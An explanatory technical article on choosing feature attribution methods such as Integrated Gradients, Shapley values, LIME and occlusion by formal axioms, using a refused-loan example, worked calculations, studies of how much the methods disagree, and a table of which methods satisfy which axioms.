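# Choosing a Feature Attribution Method by Formal Axioms and by What the Explanation Must Do

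## What is a feature attribution, and why choose a method by axioms?

A feature attribution method explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a positive or negative number for its contribution to the output. Engineers use these numbers to look for faults in a model, and lenders use them to write refusal letters. Many methods exist, and they can give different numbers for the same prediction. One way to choose between them is by *axioms*, which are exact properties that researchers think a good method should have.

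### A refused loan

Suppose a lender uses a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will repay, and lends to anyone who scores 0.60 or more. The lender refuses one applicant, who scores 0.45. An attribution method might return the last column of this table, in which all the figures are imaginary.

| Feature | Baseline | Applicant | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | $3,200 | $3,900 | +0.05 |
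| Share of available credit in use | 30% | 85% | −0.18 |
| Missed payments in the past year | 0 | 1 | −0.10 |
| Age of oldest account | 9 years | 7 years | −0.02 |
| Weekday of the application | Monday | Thursday | 0.00 |

The *model* is a function that turns the applicant's details, called *features*, into a score. The *baseline* is the input with which the method compares the applicant, here a fairly ordinary customer whom the model scores at 0.70. Some methods use a distribution of customers instead. Each number in the last column is an *attribution*, and the full column is the attribution vector, which divides the difference between 0.70 and 0.45 among the five features.

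*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) justifies using a baseline by the way people assign blame, which is to compare an outcome with what would have happened without the supposed cause. For a network that recognises objects in pictures, the paper uses an all-black image as the baseline. A loan application has no such obvious baseline, and the choice can change the attributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with a model that multiplies two features, for an input where both equal 1. Each feature gets half the credit with a baseline of (0, 0), but the second gets all of it with a baseline of (1, 0), because only the second feature differs from that baseline.

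Most methods belong to one of three families. Gradient methods start from the slope of the output, which is how fast the score changes when one feature changes slightly. *Integrated Gradients* (IG), introduced by Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up these slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley methods add the features one at a time in random order and assign each feature the average change in the score when it is added. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presented SHAP, a group of methods for estimating these averages. Perturbation methods run the model on altered copies of the input and record the outputs. The best known, LIME, fits a simple linear model to those outputs and uses its coefficients as the attributions.

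### No answer key

The true attributions for a model's predictions are usually unknown, so we can't choose a method by measuring which is most accurate. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the obvious substitute tests and rejected them. One test alters the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the network's score falls, but the score may fall only because the altered picture is unlike anything in the training data. Another test measures how much of the attribution lies inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. That works only if the network ignores the surroundings, and in their picture of a cabbage butterfly, the leaf may well contribute to the prediction too. For every test they could think of, they couldn't tell whether a bad result came from the test, the model or the attribution method.

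Explanations are still hard to evaluate, except on artificial data. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that counted more than 400 evaluation metrics in 41 families, with no consensus on how to judge an explanation. Hesse and colleagues built artificial pictures of toy birds out of separate parts, so that an experimenter can remove a wing cleanly and see how far the model's output drops. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend the idea to black-and-white images, tables and time series.

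Even this kind of truth depends on a definition. In the model that multiplies two features, if "removing" a feature means setting it to zero, removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0. Each feature then has a true importance of 1, and the two importances add up to twice the output. IG and the Shapley value instead give each feature a half. Both answers are correct under their own definitions of a contribution.

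One reason to use axioms is that they make the idea explicit. Sarpong and Commey also stress a practical advantage, which is that a proof that a method has some property does not depend on a particular dataset or network, whereas a good benchmark result may not hold on another benchmark.

### From dividing a payoff to dividing a prediction

The axioms come from economics and are older than the methods. In *A value for n-person games* (1953), Lloyd Shapley asked what taking part in a cooperative game is worth to a player, and deduced a unique answer from three axioms. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value* lists them as efficiency, symmetry and linearity. If a group accounts for everything that any coalition can earn, efficiency in this version requires its members' shares to add up to exactly the group's total. This also means that a useless player's share must be zero, because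 adding that player to the group doesn't change the total.

*The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) gives an easy way to work out each player's share. The players arrive in random order, and each receives the average of what they add on arrival. In one example, a landlord owns a cornfield but does no work, and the peasants own no land. Suppose there are two peasants, and the crop is worth 6 with one labourer and 9 with two. The landlord adds nothing if he arrives first, 6 if he arrives second and 9 if he arrives last, so his share is the average, 5. The peasants split the remaining 4 equally. In a Shapley attribution, the features are the players and the prediction takes the place of the crop.

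*Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (Aumann and Shapley, 1968) was the step towards IG. It extended the Shapley value to games with a continuum of players, each too small to matter alone. The formula for these games, which Shapley had already used in the 1967 paper, adds up marginal rates as all the inputs grow in proportion from zero to their full amounts. Economists then applied both the Shapley value and this formula to *cost sharing*, which means dividing the cost of a joint project among people who demanded different amounts of it.

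*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) extends the rules from costs to changes in any quantity. Its main example is a firm that buys a good abroad. The firm's spending is the amount it buys, times the foreign price, times the exchange rate. From one quarter to the next, the amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the slope at the end point attributes 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange rate. These add up to 130.5, so a manager who set bonuses by them would blame departments for spending that never happened. Using each slope's average along the straight line from the old values to the new instead gives about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which do sum to 86. Unlike a cost share, such an attribution can sensibly be negative, as most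 of those in the loan table are.

Others had begun to apply Shapley's rule directly to predictions. According to Sarpong and Commey, Štrumbelj and Kononenko divided the difference between a model's expected output and its actual prediction among the feature values, and estimated the shares by sampling. Two papers published in 2017 introduced the methods that now dominate. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all describe a prediction as a sum of feature effects, and that only Shapley values meet three conditions on such a sum, given a choice of how to represent an absent feature. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the Aumann–Shapley rule to neural networks and called the method Integrated Gradients (IG). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later researchers found counterexamples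 to the original claim that IG is unique, partly because neural networks are not much like cost functions.

### Five axioms in words

*Completeness* requires the attributions to sum to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. In the loan table they sum to −0.25, which is 0.45 minus 0.70. The end-point slopes in the purchasing example did not satisfy completeness. Game theorists call the property efficiency, and Lundberg and Lee call their version local accuracy. Sundararajan and colleagues think it matters most when someone uses the score as a number, for instance to set an insurance premium.

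*Dummy*, also called null player or sensitivity (b), requires an attribution of zero for any feature the model does not depend on. If changing the weekday never changes anyone's score, the weekday gets 0.

*Symmetry* requires equal attributions for interchangeable features. For example, if a model uses only the sum of two card balances, and both balances are $500 in the application and zero in the baseline, they must get the same attribution. The Shapley and IG literatures define interchangeable features differently.

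*Linearity* requires that when models are added or averaged, their attributions are added or averaged in the same way. If a lender averages two models, and credit use gets −0.20 in one and −0.10 in the other, it must get −0.15 in the averaged model.

*Implementation invariance* requires a method to give the same attributions for any two models that compute the same function. If a three-layer network and a ten-layer network give every possible applicant the same score, the method must give the refused applicant the same explanation for both. Training can produce different parameters that compute the same function, and without this axiom the reasons given for a refusal could depend on which parameters it produced.

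In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove that when a model depends on a single feature, completeness and dummy require that feature to get the whole difference in output from the baseline. Adding linearity extends this result to any model that is a sum of one-feature terms, such as a simple points-based credit scorecard, where each feature must get the change in its own term. Methods that satisfy all three axioms and share a baseline can therefore disagree only where features interact. Taimeskhanov and Garreau see this rigidity as a drawback and keep only linearity, but a lender with a scorecard might well see it as an advantage.

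### What the explanation must do

An *explanation requirement* is something people must be able to learn from an explanation or do with it, because a particular user needs it or a law requires it. Several such requirements apply to the refused loan.

An engineer at the lender wants to find a faulty feature, such as a field that a broken data feed has filled with zeros. She needs to know what the model does, even where it has learnt nonsense. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish this from the question of what really drives the outcome. The Dummy axiom helps her somewhat, because if a method satisfies it, a nonzero attribution for the weekday proves that the model uses the weekday. But a zero attribution doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature. In the multiplication example with the baseline (1, 0), the first feature gets zero although the model depends on it.

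The applicant wants to know what to change. Researchers call changes that would lead to a better decision *recourse*. Completeness does not guarantee that lowering credit use to 30% would add back 0.18 and raise the score to 0.63, above the cut-off. The −0.18 is credit use's share of a difference produced by all the features together, and the applicant may recover some of it only if the missed payment is removed as well.

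In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2024) measured how often such advice would fail. They trained models on three public credit datasets and listed, for each refused person, up to four of the highest-scoring features. For a logistic regression on one of these datasets, FICO's data on home equity credit lines, 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists contained no single feature that the person could have changed to get approved. Even a perfect list would have failed for 59% of the people refused, because no change would have helped 22.2% of them and another 36.8% would have had to change several features at once. Among the other 41%, the SHAP list contained a useful feature for little more than half, and the LIME list for fewer than one in five.

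In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. Cheon and colleagues say lenders usually score the features with SHAP or LIME and list the top few in a letter. A true reason may not be useful as advice. If the age of an account counted against the applicant, an honest lender may have to say so, even though she can only wait. The letter also lets her catch mistakes, even in features she couldn't have changed. For example, she can dispute a missed payment listed in the letter if she paid on time.

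These people need different things from the same five numbers, and the axioms address none of those needs. They include no cut-off, no list of what a person can change and no standard for a principal reason. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for moderately rich model classes and without strong further assumptions, completeness and linearity do not ensure that a user beats random guessing at finding recourse or spotting a spurious feature. Does a method that satisfies the axioms give the engineer, the applicant or the lender what each needs, or only a consistent way to divide up the score?

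## How do the three families compute their numbers, and how far do they disagree?

The three-feature model f = x₁ · x₂² · x₃ is enough to show how the methods work and why they disagree. Every method below starts from this model, the input x = (1, 1, 1), where the output is 1, and the baseline x′ = (0, 0, 0), where the output is 0.

### Methods that use slopes

The *plain gradient* gives each feature the slope of the output with respect to that feature, ∂f/∂xᵢ, at the input. In the example, the slopes are x₂²x₃, 2x₁x₂x₃ and x₁x₂², which equal 1, 2 and 1 at (1, 1, 1). Neural-network software computes all the slopes together by working back from the output to the inputs, so the method takes one forward and one backward pass, however many features there are. The user needs access to the model's internals, and the output has to change smoothly. A decision tree's output is flat except where it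 jumps, so its slopes are no use.

A slope measures how much the output changes per unit of a feature, regardless of the feature's size. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, correctly rank the second investment higher for deciding where to put the next dollar. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first investment correctly ranks higher by contribution, because it accounts for $105,000 of the predicted capital and the second for only $10,000.

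To get a contribution instead of a rate, *gradient times difference* multiplies each slope by the feature's distance from the baseline:

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

With a baseline of zero, this method is usually called gradient times input. Every difference in the example is 1, so the attributions are again 1, 2 and 1. They add up to 4, although the output rose by only 1, because the slopes are steeper at the input than between the baseline and the input.

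The opposite error is also possible. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a function of one feature that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The slope is zero on the flat part, so for an input there the feature gets no credit for a rise that it alone produced. If the lender's score stopped falling once credit use passed 80%, the refused applicant, whose credit use is 85%, would get an attribution of zero for it.

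IG avoids both errors by averaging the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the line travelled. In the example, the line runs through the points (α, α, α), where the slopes are α³, 2α³ and α³. The average of α³ between 0 and 1 is 1/4, so the attributions are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which add up to 1.

Software replaces the integral with an average over equally spaced points, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the right total, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend checking the sum and adding points if it is off. In the example, their formula gives a sum of about 1.10 with 20 points and 1.02 with 100, so checking would show that 20 points are too few.

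### Methods that switch features off

*Leave-one-out occlusion* sets one feature to its baseline value and measures how far the output falls:

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to xᵢ′)

In the example, setting any one feature to zero makes the whole product zero, so each feature gets 1 and the sum is 3. The user only needs to be able to run the model, once for the original input and once for each feature. That is quick for a credit model with 20 features, but images have thousands of pixels, and Ancona and colleagues mention perturbation methods that take hours for a single image. Covering the image with square patches saves time, but they found that the patch size changes which parts look important.

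The Shapley value also switches features on and off, but in every possible combination. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, gave the name *Baseline Shapley* to the version in which absent features take their values from a single baseline. Write f(S) for the output when the features in a set S have their input values and all the others have their baseline values. With d features in total, the attribution of feature i is

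Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ f(S with i added) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i, so the formula is the average over random orders of arrival that the landlord and the peasants used. In the example, the output stays at 0 until the last feature arrives, and that feature gets the whole 1. Each feature comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3, and the sum is 1.

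An exact Baseline Shapley calculation needs the model's output for every combination of features, which takes 8 runs for 3 features and about a million for 20. Software therefore often samples orderings of the features instead. Even one ordering takes about as many runs as there are features, which Sundararajan and colleagues point out is 10,000 for an image of 100 by 100 pixels. IG needs at most a few hundred passes for the same image. But Baseline Shapley works on any model the user can run, including decision trees and a vendor's model that the lender can query but not inspect.

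### Methods that fit a line

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. The user first divides the input into parts that a person can understand, such as words or patches of an image. LIME then makes random *masks*, which are lists of the parts to keep and the parts to switch off, and runs the model on the altered input for each mask. It weights each result by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the altered input and the original and σ sets how quickly the weight fades. Finally it chooses the linear function g that minimises

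Σ weight × (model's output − g)² + a penalty for complexity

In the paper, the penalty limits g to a fixed number of parts, and the coefficients of g are the attributions. LIME uses only the model's outputs, and its running time depends mainly on the number of masks and the speed of the model. In 2016, explaining a prediction on a laptop took under three seconds for a forest of 1,000 decision trees with 5,000 masks, and about ten minutes for Google's Inception image network.

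The example has only eight possible masks, so we can fit a linear function to all of them, with equal weights and no penalty. The output is 1 when all three features are on and 0 for the other seven masks. A feature's coefficient is then the average output with the feature on minus the average with it off. One of the four masks that include x₁ has an output of 1, so the first average is 1/4, and the second is 0. Each feature therefore gets 1/4, and the sum is 3/4. The fit also has a constant of −1/4, so it predicts 1/2 for the input itself, where the model's output is 1, because a linear function cannot match a product of features on every mask.

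LIME's actual weights favour masks close to the input. If σ is very small, almost all the weight falls on the full input and the three masks with one feature off. A linear model fits those four points exactly with coefficients of 1, 1 and 1, the same values that occlusion gives. Changing σ alone can therefore move each attribution from 1/4 to 1 for the same prediction.

Lundberg and Lee asked whether some choice of weights would make LIME's regression produce Shapley values. They proved that the right weight for a mask with s of the d features on is

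(d − 1) / [ (number of masks with s features on) × s × (d − s) ]

with no complexity penalty. *KernelSHAP* is LIME's regression with these weights. For the empty mask and the full one the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite, and the line has to match the model's output exactly at the baseline and at the input. In the example this fixes the constant at 0 and makes the coefficients add up to 1. The other six masks all have a weight of 1/3 and an output of 0, and they treat the three features alike, so each coefficient is 1/3, as in Baseline Shapley.

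When there are too many masks to run the model on all of them, KernelSHAP samples them. Lundberg and Lee report that this takes fewer runs than sampling orderings to reach similar accuracy. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) explains that the usual implementation fills in absent features from a sample of data instead of one baseline. The regression is the same in both cases.

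### One prediction, several correct answers

The methods have now produced five different sets of numbers for the same prediction.

| Method | x₁, x₂, x₃ | Sum | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1, 2, 1 | 4 | How fast does the output change if this feature alone changes slightly? |
| Gradient times difference | 1, 2, 1 | 4 | How far would the output fall if this feature went back to its baseline value and the present slope held all the way? |
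| IG | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1 | How much of the change comes from this feature if all the features move together from baseline to input? |
| Baseline Shapley | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | How much does switching this feature on add, averaged over all orders? |
| Occlusion | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | How far does the output fall if this feature alone goes back to its baseline value? |
| Equal-weight linear fit | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 3/4 | How much higher is the average output over all masks when this feature is on? |

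None of these answers is a mistake. On a linear model, every method in the table except the plain gradient would give the same attributions, as Ancona and colleagues prove for gradient times input, IG and occlusion. The differences come from curves in the model and from *interactions*, effects that features have only in combination.

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) proves that each of the fourteen attributions is a weighted sum of features' independent effects and their interactions, and that the methods differ mainly in the weights. In the paper's example, a model recognises a study room by adding 3 points for a book and another 2 if a desk, a lamp and a book are all present, so a picture with all three scores 5. The Shapley value splits the 2 points equally, so the book gets 3⅔ and the desk and the lamp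 get ⅔ each. Occlusion gives the 2 points to every object, because removing any one of them loses both points. The book then gets 5 and the desk and the lamp get 2 each, for a total of 9 rather than the model's score of 5.

Ancona and colleagues saw the same thing in a network that classifies handwritten digits. They deleted pixels from an image of a zero, starting with the highest attributions. At first the score fell faster when they followed occlusion's ranking, but after about 20 pixels, following IG's ranking lowered it more. Occlusion tests each pixel alone, and in a bright area removing one pixel hardly changes the score. IG seems to be better at finding pixels that matter as a group.

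IG and Baseline Shapley are harder to choose between, because both divide up exactly the change in the output. Sundararajan and Najmi explain the difference with a cube that has the baseline at one corner and the input at the opposite one. Baseline Shapley follows the edges, changing one feature completely before the next, while IG follows the diagonal. In the example, every feature is 0 or 1 at the corners, where squaring has no effect, so Baseline Shapley would give the same attributions if the model were x₁ · x₂ · x₃. Inside the cube, the square doubles the slope of x₂, which affects IG. If we cut each feature's change into many tiny steps and take all the steps in random order, the average path approaches the diagonal, and the Shapley value approaches IG.

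*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo, 2022) works out when the choice between the two methods matters. They agree on smooth models that are sums of one-feature terms, and also on plain products such as x₁ · x₂. They disagree on x₁ · x₂². If both features go from 0 to 1, Baseline Shapley gives them 1/2 each, while IG gives 1/3 to the first and 2/3 to the second. When the team fitted neural networks to two sets of simulated data, the differences were not very large. They recommend Baseline Shapley, mainly because it also works on tree-based models, which are common with tabular data. Their simulations were limited, but a lender that uses tree-based models can't use IG anyway.

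In other cases the difference determines which features appear in an explanation. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two ratings, the baseline is zero for both, and an applicant has ratings of 1 and 3. IG attributes the whole output to the first rating because the second never limits the result. Baseline Shapley gives each rating 1/2 because neither raises the output until the other is present. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented IG, admit that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

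### How far the methods disagree on real models

The best-known measurement is in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (February 2022), for which Krishna, Han and colleagues first asked 25 data scientists at American companies what they would count as a disagreement. Of these, 24 said they could not compare the raw numbers from different methods, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are on different scales. They instead compared the top five to ten features, looking at which ones appeared, in what order and with which signs. One recalled two explanations of the same refused loan. A bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one and against it in the other.

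Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four count how many top features two explanations share, and how many of those also match in position, in sign, or in both. The other two compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features, which can be all of them. They then applied LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, IG and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The models classified criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

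For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset that describes defendants by seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for at least some defendants. The methods' top-five lists looked more alike, but any two lists of five drawn from seven features must share at least three. Disagreement was generally worse on German Credit, a dataset that describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20 features. It was worse still on news articles, where most pairs of methods put only about one or none of the top eleven words in the same position.

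Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with IG, but the two pairs strongly disagreed with each other. This split follows from the formulas. The first pair measures rates and the second measures contributions, as in the investment example, so they would disagree even on a linear model. Agreement also depends on how the user divides up the input. On photographs divided into patches, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked the patches almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On single pixels, the correlation between IG and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

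SHAP and LIME still disagree in newer measurements on credit data. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), they share eight of their top ten features for a credit-risk model, but the model has only 17 features, so two random lists of ten would share about six. The order of the eight shared features agrees so weakly that chance could explain it. LIME's most important feature, owning a home, ranks eleventh under SHAP. These are rankings for the whole model, so they don't show how often the reasons given to one applicant would change. *XALIGN* (2026) compares LIME with KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models, and finds that the methods sometimes give the same range of a feature's values attributions with different signs or sizes. On German Credit, all three did agree about several features, including the length and amount of the loan.

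A single method can also produce different attributions when the random seed changes. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found that agreement between seeds was mostly below 0.6. IG was generally the most reliable method, while LIME was often barely better than shuffled numbers when the features were very short slices of sound.

### How practitioners choose

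Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which one they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the pairs that included it and gradient times input in 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave were about the method in general, such as its theory or how recently it was published. In another third, participants said one explanation fitted their intuition better, and in 23% they said LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

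Intuition is a poor guide for an engineer looking for faults, because if she prefers the explanation that looks sensible, she may miss nonsense the model has learnt. The data scientist who described the bankruptcy case would trust the prediction only if the bankruptcy counted towards the refusal. That is a reasonable test of the model, but it can't show which explanation describes the model correctly.

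Fourteen participants said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven settled them with personal rules, such as using a favourite method or the one that was easiest to implement, and five had no way to settle them. These 12 of the 14 are the basis for the paper's widely quoted figure that 86% choose arbitrarily or don't know what to do. Only the other two mentioned measuring how faithful each explanation was to the model. The sample is small, but it fits the interviews, in which 21 of the 25 data scientists had often run into disagreements.

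Some researchers try to remove the disagreement instead. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods one of the model's training goals. This may give a lender a model that is easier to explain, but it doesn't show which explanation of the old model was right. *GRANITE* (2026) keeps the model unchanged and divides the possible inputs into regions where feature interactions or correlations matter less, so that the methods agree more within each region. But methods can agree simply because they are alike. KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so their agreement is weak evidence that the user needs a Shapley value.

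Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. At least one participant in the 2022 study reasoned this way, choosing IG over SmoothGrad as more rigorous "based on the paper and axioms".

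## Which methods satisfy which axioms?

Axioms can guide the choice of a method only if we know which methods satisfy them, and published tables are sometimes wrong about this. A proof or a single counterexample settles each case, but we first need to state the axioms exactly. Aᵢ(f) is the attribution of feature i when the model is f, the input is x and the baseline is x′. As in the Shapley formula, f(S) is the output with only the features in S switched on.

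- *Completeness*: the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′).
- *Sensitivity (a)*: if x and x′ differ only in feature i, and f(x) ≠ f(x′), then Aᵢ(f) ≠ 0.
- *Dummy*: if changing feature i never changes f, whatever values the other features have, then Aᵢ(f) = 0.
- *Symmetry*: if features i and j are interchangeable, then Aᵢ(f) = Aⱼ(f).
- *Linearity*: Aᵢ(af + bg) = aAᵢ(f) + bAᵢ(g) for any models f and g and any numbers a and b.
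- *Implementation invariance*: if f and g have the same output for every input, then Aᵢ(f) = Aᵢ(g).
- *Consistency*: if adding feature i to S raises f(S) by at least as much as it raises g(S), for every set S without i, then Aᵢ(f) ≥ Aᵢ(g).
- *Continuity*: Aᵢ(f) is a continuous function of x, so it never jumps.

Sensitivity (a), which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, requires that if a customer differs from the baseline customer in only one feature and their scores differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. Lundberg and Lee's consistency axiom requires that if a lender revises its model so that income always adds at least as much to the score as before, income's attribution does not fall. Continuity requires that two applicants with almost identical details get almost identical explanations.

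### Two meanings of symmetry

In the Shapley literature, two features are interchangeable if switching on either one has the same effect, whichever other features are already on. This condition depends only on f(S), so it concerns only inputs that mix input values with baseline values. In the IG literature, two features are interchangeable if swapping their values leaves the output unchanged for every input. The axiom applies only when the two features also share the same input value and the same baseline value.

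The two versions differ on the model x₁ · x₂² · x₃. When every feature is 0 or 1, squaring has no effect, so the on/off version requires equal attributions. The function is not symmetric in x₁ and x₂, because the values 2, 3 and 1 give 18, while swapping the first two gives 12. The function version therefore doesn't require equal attributions for x₁ and x₂, and IG can give x₂ twice as much as x₁ without violating it.

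The on/off version is stronger. If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have the same input value and the same baseline value, then switching on one must have the same effect as switching on the other. A method that satisfies the on/off version therefore also satisfies the function version.

The function version rarely applies to a loan application. It can apply to two card balances, but no sensible credit model gives the same score after someone swaps the values of monthly income and missed payments. It is more useful for pixels, which all have the same scale.

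### Which axioms imply which

Completeness implies sensitivity (a), as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, because when only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature must account for the whole difference in output. Strictly, this also requires that a feature with the same value in the input and the baseline gets zero attribution, a condition Lundberg and Lee call *missingness*. Without it, a method could give the whole difference to a feature that hasn't changed. IG, DeepLIFT and Baseline Shapley meet this condition.

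Completeness does not imply dummy. A method that divides the difference between the prediction and the baseline equally among all the features is complete, but it gives the weekday as much attribution as income even when the model ignores the weekday.

Consistency implies implementation invariance. Two networks that compute the same function have the same f(S) for every S, so each feature adds the same amount to every S in both networks. Applying consistency in both directions then shows that each feature's attribution must be equal in the two networks.

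Linearity and dummy together also imply invariance, provided that linearity applies to the networks themselves and not only to the functions they compute. If f and g are two networks that compute the same function, the combined network f − g always outputs zero. Every feature of f − g therefore gets zero attribution by dummy, so the attributions for f and g are equal by linearity. A linear method that breaks invariance therefore also breaks dummy.

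Completeness and continuity can conflict. A decision tree's output jumps at each threshold, and a complete method's attributions must jump there too, because their sum jumps with the output.

### Ten methods against the axioms

Two of the methods in the table, *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) and DeepLIFT, are older alternatives to IG for neural networks. LRP divides the output among the units in the layer before and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input. DeepLIFT works similarly but divides the output's difference from the baseline. Path-dependent TreeSHAP replaces absent features with averages taken from the tree.

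The table is based on the one in Sarpong and Commey's survey, with changes to the cells that a proof or counterexample contradicts. "Smooth" means the axiom holds if the model has no kinks. "Limit" means it holds only as the number of sampled masks grows, and "Masks" means it holds if both explanations use the same masks. "Rule" means the answer depends on LRP's propagation rule, and "Weights" means it depends on LIME's weights. A dash means the axiom does not apply.

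| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity (a) | Dummy | Symmetry (on/off) | Symmetry (function) | Linearity | Invariance | Consistency | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Smooth |
| Gradient times difference | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Smooth |
| IG | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Smooth |
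| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Smooth |
| LRP | If f(x′) = 0 | Rule | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Rule |
| Baseline Shapley, exact | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| KernelSHAP, sampled masks | Yes | Yes | Limit | Limit | Limit | Masks | Masks | Limit | Masks |
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent | Yes | – | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | – |
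| Occlusion, one feature at a time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LIME, all masks, no penalty | No | Yes | Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weights | Yes |

For Baseline Shapley, occlusion and LIME, "Yes" under continuity assumes that the model itself is continuous. Path-dependent TreeSHAP is complete relative to the average output on the training data, since it has no single baseline.

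Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that IG is linear because the slope of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the slopes. IG satisfies dummy because the slope for an unused feature is zero all along the path. It satisfies completeness because, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding up the slopes along the path gives the total change in output.

IG fails consistency because x₁ · x₂ · x₃ and x₁ · x₂² · x₃ have the same f(S) for every S, but x₁ gets 1/3 in the first model and 1/4 in the second. Occlusion passes because its attribution is one of the effects that the axiom compares. Sarpong and Commey leave occlusion's consistency cell and the plain gradient's symmetry cell blank. The plain gradient fails the on/off version of symmetry, but it passes the function version because two symmetric features with equal values have equal slopes.

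### Where slopes fail

Sundararajan and colleagues use f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, as a counterexample to the gradient. ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope at the input is zero, so the plain gradient and gradient times difference both break sensitivity (a). For IG, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line from baseline to input and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in f.

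Kinks cause a different problem for IG, which can give completely different explanations for two nearly identical inputs with nearly identical outputs. Take ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0). For the input (1, 0.99) the output is 0.01, and IG gives 1 and −0.99. For (1, 1.01) the output is 0, and IG gives 0 and 0. This happens because the path from the baseline to the first input runs just inside the sloping region, while the path to the second runs just outside it. DeepLIFT jumps in the same way, but the Baseline Shapley values change only from 0.505 and −0.495 to 0.5 and −0.5.

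IG may not exist if the path runs along a kink. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(x₁, x₂) with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). Sarpong and Commey mark IG as continuous without conditions, but that holds only for smooth models, and many neural networks use ReLUs, which are not smooth.

### Why occlusion and LIME miss completeness

As in the study-room example, occlusion can count the same interaction several times. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of x₁ · x₂ · x₃ with the values 2, 3 and 4. Setting any one feature to zero lowers the output from 24 to 0, so occlusion gives each feature 24, for a total of 72.

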